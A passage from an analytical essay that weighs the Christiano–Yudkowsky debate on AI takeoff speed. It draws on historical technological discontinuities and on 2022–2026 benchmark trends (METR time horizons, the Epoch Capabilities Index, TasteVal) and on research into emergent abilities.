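His main defence was still that hardly anyone had been spending money on Go before DeepMind. A week earlier, he had told Yudkowsky that he would have predicted the result by looking at how Elo rises with research spending, then asking what happens when a whole DeepMind team replaces one person (Christiano and colleagues).

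Yudkowsky replied that people can always tell such stories afterwards. He didn't remember anyone in AI saying, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to overtake the top professionals. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee, and he hadn't disagreed. Christiano said that an earlier paper on neural networks for Go had made AlphaGo easy to predict, and Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano had said so at the time.

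Shulman, at least, had acted on the argument before the result was known. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, he said that DeepMind's enormous increase in spending on Go was a big part of why he had bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee. His win is only modest support for the spending theory, because he had also extrapolated from the version that played Fan Hui and considered how DeepMind decides when to arrange a match.

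Chess is a useful comparison because programmers had worked on it much harder. Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that its trend would steepen a little around Deep Blue, IBM's champion program of the 1990s, and again with DeepMind's systems. AI Impacts looked at the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump of more than ten years. Progress was so even that the 2008 rating stands out for being four years ahead of the trend.

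### Ten jumps of a century or more

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied the formula to 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It found 88 jumps of at least 10 years, including 39 of at least 100 years, which it called large.

Many of these jumps were measured against past data too uneven or sparse to extrapolate with confidence. The researchers therefore also judged which jumps were "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

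| Event | Year | Measure | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
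| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The figure for nuclear weapons can be checked roughly. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another eleven doublings. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, that is more than 5,000 years of progress. However, AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, though it had little evidence on their cost.

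Some of the other jumps mattered much less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month.

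But the researchers found no jump from some very important inventions. Penicillin did not produce one in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, and that trend was only two years long.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend in liner speeds. But no aeroplane could fly that far until 1919, when aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the liners. The first crossing therefore added sixteen years of aeroplane improvement to the Atlantic speed record all at once.

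Someone following aviation could have predicted this. Grace makes the same point about missiles. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted that a jump would come as soon as rockets had the range. This supports Christiano's view that good forecasters look at the right trends, but it also fits Yudkowsky's argument that a technology can be nearly useless for some purpose until it crosses a threshold.

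Jumps were more common in measures of a product's features than in measures of what the product is for. AI Impacts had 16 trends in features, such as the size of ships, that are desirable but not the main point of the product. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, including two large ones. Six other trends measured roughly what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day. Those six had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

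That is what Christiano and Shah would expect if people work hardest on what they care about most. But six trends aren't many, and nobody at AI Impacts had tested the connection with effort directly. Grace lists it as an open question.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBCO was discovered and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A jump may therefore be a sign of faster progress to come, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

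### How common are they really?

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it studied, but that isn't the chance that any given technology will have one, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, then studied those for which they could find data. They left out measures that somebody could construct just to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street, but AI Impacts still describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

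The ten events also overlap, since four of them concern how fast something could cross the Atlantic. But the researchers may have missed some jumps, because they examined some trends for only a short part of their history.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read a little about each technology and judged whether it had made a jump. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the sample. If a closer study confirmed a third of those as large and robust, the share would be 4 in 50, which he rounded to 10%.

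Sempere's sample is fairer, but his measurements are much looser, since he relied on his own judgment and suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. A commenter familiar with the AI Impacts work compared the two lists and noted that AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's technologies and found jumps in only three, all large and robust. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, so his quick judgments probably do overstate the number.

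The two studies agree better on frequency. AI Impacts found that an average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. Sempere thought only a tenth of technologies ever have such a jump, and he estimated a 1% chance per year for those that do, which also comes to 0.1% a year across all technologies. The agreement is partly luck, because AI Impacts and Sempere chose and measured their cases so differently.

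### Industries and prototypes

Christiano and Yudkowsky could accept all these figures and still disagree about which ones apply to AI. Christiano expected AI to develop like computers, cars, solar panels or genome sequencing. He described his disagreement with Yudkowsky as "innovation" against "industry". He argued that new inventions rarely have a big effect at once, because they start small and have become industries by the time they matter.

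Yudkowsky thought Christiano's essay had taken competitive manufacturing as its model without arguing for that choice. In such an industry, many firms make small improvements, which add up to a product that gets perhaps 10% better every year. He compared AI instead to the first working example of a technology, such as the Wright Flyer or the first atomic pile. An almost critical pile did exist before the critical one, he wrote, but only an hour before.

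Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that this was also why so few people were working on it. The AI Impacts figures support him on airspeed, where records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. But the Atlantic record jumped by 351 years in 1919, after a world war had turned aviation into an industry. So aviation's growth into an industry made progress smoother but didn't prevent a very large jump on a measure that many people cared about.

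They argued longest about the atomic bomb, which Christiano considered the most extreme plausible case. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of today's dollars. The United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending at the time, and the project took a couple of percent of the American total. Christiano thought it was no coincidence that the country spending the most had built the bomb. He said that if the United States had waited a few more years and spent some tens of billions more, the bomb would have improved destruction per dollar significantly, but not absurdly. Shulman also thought the big gains in military power per dollar came in the following decade, with the hydrogen bomb.

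Yudkowsky answered that this method could be used to dismiss any jump. Even nuclear weapons may look ordinary if the destruction is divided by the whole arms industry's spending. I think he is right that cost per unit of damage misses something here. A government has a new problem when one aircraft can destroy a city, whatever the explosive cost.

It is also unclear how much of the suddenness came from physics. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant called it a mistake to attribute all of it to the energy of a supercritical mass, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work, but another participant disagreed.

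Yudkowsky doubted that investors smooth out changes, even when they are paying attention. Stocks connected with Evergrande, a troubled Chinese property company, were falling sharply that week, though he had read about its problems several weeks earlier. He asked why investment in AI should arrive early and evenly if well-informed traders react so late. Christiano pointed out that the wider market was down only 1.5%, and Yudkowsky said he had meant the swings in stocks closely connected with Evergrande.

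Another weakness of the comparison with industries is that it depends on where one draws the boundaries of a field. In 1903, many people were working on flight if balloons and airships count, but few were working on powered aeroplanes. The fairest rule is to define a field by what buyers and funders wanted beforehand, which for AI means broad usefulness rather than any particular technique.

No comparison would fully satisfy Yudkowsky, because he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different". He said that if AI were just like coal or nuclear weapons, he wouldn't be much more worried about it than about those.

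### A base rate for a heavily funded field

For a jump of a century or more on a central measure of performance, 0.1% a year seems a reasonable starting point, or about 1% over a decade. Heavy funding should probably lower that estimate. Sempere's estimate for AI was higher. He guessed a 30% chance that AI would ever have a large, robust jump and, if it would, a 2% chance of one each year. Together these give between 5% and 6% over a decade, but he said he had not reached the numbers in a principled way.

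The frequency of ten-year jumps is harder to estimate. The six trends that measured a product's main purpose contained only two such jumps, so a rate below 1% a year is plausible for a field where many people are already trying hard. Shulman similarly saw nothing in the evidence on software like ten years of gains arriving in one year, and still less on measures that mattered to bigger markets.

Leads of three or four years over the trend fall below the AI Impacts threshold, so the study doesn't show how often they happen. Chess and image recognition each had a lead of about that size. On Christiano's view, a few AI models that far ahead of trend would not be surprising.

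The base rate of jumps is much lower in fields that have long been well funded than in fields where funding has just increased. Progress in computer Go jumped when a large laboratory took it up, and the atomic bomb followed a sharp rise in spending on explosives research. One commenter on Sempere's post argued that this made a jump in AI less likely, because such a large and sudden rise in investment was no longer feasible. He estimated that a Manhattan Project for AI would cost about $1 trillion, when the largest projects cost about $100 million. But AI developers were already increasing their use of computing power so quickly that even this 10,000-fold increase would put them slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

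His calculation also shows a weakness in measuring jumps in years of progress. Four years' worth is hardly noticeable in a slow field but can be an enormous change in one growing as fast as AI, and the formula would still count it as smaller than the jump in Go. A low base rate for ten-year jumps is therefore less reassuring about AI than about a slow field such as bridge building.

To weigh the two views, suppose a ten-year jump in AI's general usefulness has a 1% chance each year on Christiano's view and a 5% chance on Yudkowsky's. Neither gave these figures, but they fit what each said about the near term. A single jump would favour Yudkowsky by five to one, while five years without one would favour Christiano by only about 1.2 to one.

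## Benchmark trends from 2022 to 2026

Most AI benchmarks are informative for only a few years. At first no model can do the tasks, and before long the best models do nearly all of them, so the scores stop showing how fast AI is improving. To follow progress for longer, researchers have to pool many tasks of different difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does this by measuring how long a task each model can complete. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and a newer benchmark, TasteVal, measures how efficiently models do AI research.

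Progress on all three kinds of measure sped up at some point after 2022. None of them contains a single jump close to ten years of progress at the earlier rate, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted.

### How METR measures a time horizon

At the start of 2026, METR's test suite had 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires skilled professionals to do the tasks and times their attempts (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person takes 10 minutes and another takes 40, the task counts as 20 minutes long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR had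 no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate of their length.

The people METR hires have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Each model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the number of minutes a person needs, *t*:

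ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α measures the model's ability, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, for example, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. This model would complete about 86% of tasks that take a person 16 minutes and about 14% of those that take 17 hours.

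A model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

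METR devised the time horizon metric after the models on its first chart already existed, so Yudkowsky's complaint about picking metrics in hindsight applies to the results for the years before 2025. The models released since then are a fairer test.

Progress through August 2025 stayed fairly close to the trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. He expected it to come from much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. By August, however, he found that the horizon's doubling time had shortened only to about 135 days, from 185 in 2024, and that there had been no very large jumps.

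In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its test suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models, but the new tasks made progress in recent years look faster.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
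| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | Not given here |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| January 2026, old tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | None published |
| January 2026, new tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | None published |
| November 2026, harder tasks added | Recent models | About 3.6 months | Not given here |

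The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means growth of about ten times a year. That is much faster than the original trend of a little over three times a year, but no faster than METR's January estimate for the period since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, also put the recent rate at about ten times a year, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. By November 2026 METR's figures showed no clear slowdown.

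One of the largest single steps came in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. At the original 196-day doubling time, that gain would have taken about eight months, so it came five or six months early. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to anything from slightly behind the trend to nearly two years ahead of it.

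Faster growth since 2025 has put AI further ahead of the original trend. The time horizon rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is nearly five doublings. These took 20 months, compared with about 31 at the original rate. AI was almost a year ahead of the original trend by the end of that period, though METR measured the two horizons on different tasks. The lead built up over many models, so it is a change in slope.

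### Reading a doubling time that shortens

When a published doubling time falls from seven months to less than four, it is natural to conclude that progress keeps accelerating. METR's own estimates for three models show why this may be wrong. The doubling time between two models is

days between releases ÷ log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon).

OpenAI released the later of the two GPT-4 versions in METR's data in November 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 476 days later, in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 came another 273 days after that, in November 2025. METR measured all three on both the old and the new tasks.

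| Period | Horizons on old tasks | Doubling time | Horizons on new tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to February 2025 | 8.5 to 56 minutes | 175 days | 3.6 to 60 minutes | 117 days |
| February to November 2025 | 56 to 289 minutes | 115 days | 60 to 320 minutes | 113 days |

Progress was about 50% faster in the second period on the old tasks, much as Greenblatt found, but almost equally fast in both periods on the new tasks. The difference comes mainly from GPT-4, whose estimated horizon fell by more than half when METR changed the tasks. On the new tasks, the horizon of that GPT-4 version could be from 1.6 to 7.5 minutes, and this uncertainty alone would put the doubling time for the first period between about 91 and 159 days.

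The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. On the new tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only about 5 minutes. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of this nearly flat stretch, which helps explain why METR's estimated doubling time since 2024 is so short.

Nguyen and Fithian found another reason that progress in late 2024 looks fast. They estimated each task's difficulty from how often AI models solved it, and 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4o was in this easier range. If their estimates are right, ability rose less in 2024 than the horizons suggest, and a larger share of the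 progress came in 2025.

METR's data fit a single change of slope around 2024 at least as well as they fit continuing acceleration. A 27-hour horizon would grow tenfold in a year if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, and about fourteenfold if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The result from one new model could hardly distinguish these patterns, because the interval for Opus 4.6 alone covered a twelvefold range. After two years, the horizon would have grown about a hundredfold with constant doubling times and over a thousandfold with shrinking ones. The shrinking times would imply an infinite horizon after three years, so that pattern could not continue for long.

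### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a time horizon requires people to do every task. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this by estimating benchmarks' difficulty from AI models' scores. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, explains that Epoch uses item-response theory, a statistical method also used to compare students who have taken different exams. Epoch estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit the scores.

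Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a medium one, and model B scores 90% on the medium one. On a standard logistic curve, 50% and 90% are 2.2 units apart. If the two benchmarks separate models equally well, the medium benchmark is 2.2 units harder than the easy one, and B is 2.2 units more capable than A. Epoch can therefore put both models on one scale even if B was never tested on the easy benchmark. B would be expected to score about 99% there, so the easy benchmark would do little to distinguish B from a better model.

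Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the difference corresponds to about 17 points a year. At that rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be about 170 points, more than eight times the difference between the two models.

Epoch AI also tested whether progress had accelerated, and found a speed-up on three measures. The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first became public in September 2024. The three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. Epoch found no speed-up on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models have no outside tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML V2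 data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up.

Progress may have sped up again since October 2025, at least at Anthropic, which has its own version of the index. METR studied the company's internal data and estimated that progress on this version had become 1.9 times as fast (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's broader estimate, reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own work on AI research probably accounted for most of the increase, but it had no decisive evidence.

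Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and suggested a different reading, in which Mythos, a larger kind of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, brought a substantial one-time gain and progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. This fits the data quite well. METR had argued against a one-time gain being the whole explanation, but this reading combines one with faster progress.

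The one-time gain dprkay describes would probably still be too small to count as a jump in this debate. The faster trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the scales are similar, ten points is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and a step of that size would equal only eight months of progress at the earlier rate.

### Research efficiency in TasteVal

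Of these measures, the closest to self-improvement is TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. It is meant to measure experimental "taste", the skill of designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The benchmark has eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resistant to hostile prompts. The model being tested only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code.

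Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Replacing the expert with this model would be like doubling the speed of the chip that runs the experiments.

The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 (interval 1.15 to 4.37) for Claude Opus 5.5. A single exponential trend fitted the 2023 to 2026 results poorly. Jaffe and Sherburn searched for the date that best divided the data and found 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0) since.

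This is the largest departure from an earlier trend in any of these series. The new trend implies three doublings between December 2025 and September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. At the old rate, they would have taken 42 months, so the models were 33 months ahead. But the old doubling time could be anywhere from 6.6 to 54 months, which puts the lead anywhere from less than a year to almost 13 years. The gain came through a series of models and two exponential trends fit it well, so it looks like a change of slope, though a very sharp one.

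However, Jaffe and Sherburn find no statistically significant break when they measure the same research by its final results. Relative to the expert's final score, the models' final scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. Better models reached a given score much sooner, but the quality of their best work did not accelerate in the same way. This may be because most attempts improve slowly towards the end, so a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier.

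The models also improved mostly by refining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human submissions didn't either, so this doesn't show that the models were worse than the experts. It leaves open whether the trend will continue if further progress requires more original ideas.

Real AI research is also less tidy than these problems. When the experimenters hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models tested fell by about half or slightly more, though with so few problems the drop could have been chance. Both multipliers fell by a similar proportion, so there was no sign that hiding the scoring method would change the measured rate of progress.

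The break matters to forecasters because taste multiplies the value of every chip used for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their new doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, the probability of runaway progress from improvements in taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as in experiments on a single chip.

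### How reliable are the trends?

Saturation is the most serious problem with using METR's series to rule out jumps. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours and one with a true horizon of 200 hours might both complete nearly all of METR's tasks. The smooth curve in the first half of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that ability was rising smoothly. METR added longer tasks in November, but long tasks are expensive to time. In the January suite, 31 tasks took at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them.

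Errors in the human completion times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with allowances for failed attempts and unreliable timings. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, and it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The remaining worry is that METR may have used stronger people on harder tasks. That error would grow with task length and could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test it.

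The statistical model also matters somewhat. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) found that treating every task as at most eight hours long would lower the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Developers may also have trained their models for the kinds of tasks METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could improve its score by training on similar work, even without meaning to. Such training could explain some of the speed-up in programming, but it is a weaker explanation for TasteVal, because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new problems and have kept them private.

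The choice of scale is a harder problem. Benchmarks show which of two models did better, but how much better depends on the units. Expanding one part of the scale puts a bend in a straight line. In Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, for example, growth looks faster in minutes than in difficulty. In TasteVal, the same experiments show a sharp break when measured by computing time but none when measured by final scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared their multiplier with the Epoch index. Before GPT-5.2, each doubling of the multiplier went with a gain of 15.7 points on the index, and afterwards with only 4.6. Faster general progress can't explain the whole break, because each point on the index came to correspond to a much larger gain in research efficiency.

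A jump of ten years is harder to create or remove by changing the scale. To hide one, a scale would have to compress a very large gain in one place. No such jump appears in any of these three measures, which different researchers built for different purposes.

Pooled scores may still be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. He extrapolated his benchmark figures from the Epoch index to METR's scale, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a moderate error would not explain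 gaps this large.

In its newest tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So the steep benchmark trends are a much better guide to work that a computer can check than to work that needs judgment.

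### What the steeper trends imply for the debate

These trends fit Christiano's view well, since he expected doubling times to shorten as AI gradually took over AI research. A doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress, if AI caused most of it, is close to what he described in 2021.

His view doesn't imply a long takeoff, though. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discussed METR's findings about Anthropic and wrote that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

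Yudkowsky can accept the same trends, because he made few firm predictions about this period. Epoch's finding that progress accelerated in programming and mathematics is a small point in his favour, because he and Shulman had agreed that sharp breaks in those fields would point to his view. But Shulman meant sharp breaks in error rates, and Epoch mostly found steeper trends. The break in TasteVal is closer to what they had in mind, though it does not appear in the final scores.

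Averaging over hundreds of tasks is another reason for caution, because it can hide a sudden gain in one skill. Yudkowsky's core of generality might first show up in a few unusual skills. At the rates assumed earlier for ten-year jumps, four years without such a jump in the average favour Christiano's view by only about 1.2 to one.

The steepening might be slightly stronger evidence. Suppose Christiano's view implied a 60% chance that AI would visibly speed up AI research by 2026 without a jump, and Yudkowsky's implied a 35% chance. The steepening would then favour Christiano's view by about 1.7 to one. Neither man gave these figures. Both figures already include the absence of a jump, so the two ratios should not be multiplied. Doubts about whether AI caused the speed-up, or whether the tests measure general ability, would bring the ratio closer to one.

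## Experiments on sudden gains in single skills

Averages can hide sudden gains in ability, so researchers looking for them have to test one skill at a time, usually in models of increasing size. Christiano and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about such gains in 2021. Yudkowsky called appeals to smooth underlying trends a shell game, while Christiano wrote in a comment that the spikes in ability Gwern Branwen had pointed to seemed to be "basically measurement artifacts".

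### Abilities that only large models have

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected other researchers' published results and plotted each model's score against the computing power used to train it. On most of the tasks, the prompt gave a few worked examples and then a new question. They looked for tasks on which scores stayed close to chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance, and showed eight of these across five families of models.

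The table gives some of their results. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM are language models from Google and DeepMind.

| Task | Models | Parameters when scores rose above chance | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, subtracting and multiplying small numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
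| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | 70 to 280 billion | 3 to 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row partly supports each side. GPT-3 had failed at Word in Context, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. PaLM later beat chance without the major design changes they had proposed, mostly because it was much larger. This fits Christiano's expectation that size and modest changes would be enough. But the ability appeared abruptly, somewhere between the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters and the one with 540 billion.

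The sizes in the table depend on the model as well as the task. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where larger versions of GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. Training a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar results with 11 billion.

We also can't convert these charts into years of progress, the way AI Impacts did with data on ships and bridges. While scores stay at chance, the rate of progress is zero, so any later gain would equal an infinite number of years at the earlier rate. The models are also far apart in size. Google trained PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so nobody knows how one with 200 billion would have scored.

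### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model succeeds only if it gets every step right. If mistakes at different steps are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

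| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, but a researcher who gave 100 of these tasks to the first two models would see hardly any successes. The researcher might conclude that these models lacked the ability and that later ones had suddenly acquired it.

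The same reasoning applies to text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct next token. If the loss on each token is ℓ, the model picks the right token with probability e^(−ℓ), and it gets L tokens right in a row with probability of about e^(−Lℓ). As models grow, loss can therefore fall smoothly while success on long answers rises steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but found that the approximation reproduces the published charts well.

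Multiple-choice tests can create jumps even when an answer has only one step. A model gets the point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 49% scores nothing, while one that gives it 51% gets full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they instead counted how many digits needed correcting in the same answers, the models improved smoothly with size. They also enlarged the test sets and found that even the smallest models sometimes gave perfect answers, more often than chance would produce.

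They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under just two measures, multiple choice and exact match. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those measures. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more convincing, direct test. LaMDA's sudden gains on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they scored the probabilities it gave to the options.

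Schaeffer and colleagues could also create jumps on purpose. They knew of no reports of abrupt gains in image recognition, so they trained networks of increasing size to classify handwritten characters. The networks improved smoothly at classifying one image, but the ability seemed to emerge suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting several images in a row right.

This is good evidence for Christiano's remark about artefacts, which he made before anyone had done these experiments. It doesn't show that every sudden gain is an artefact, and Schaeffer and colleagues say so.

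### When partial credit is worth something

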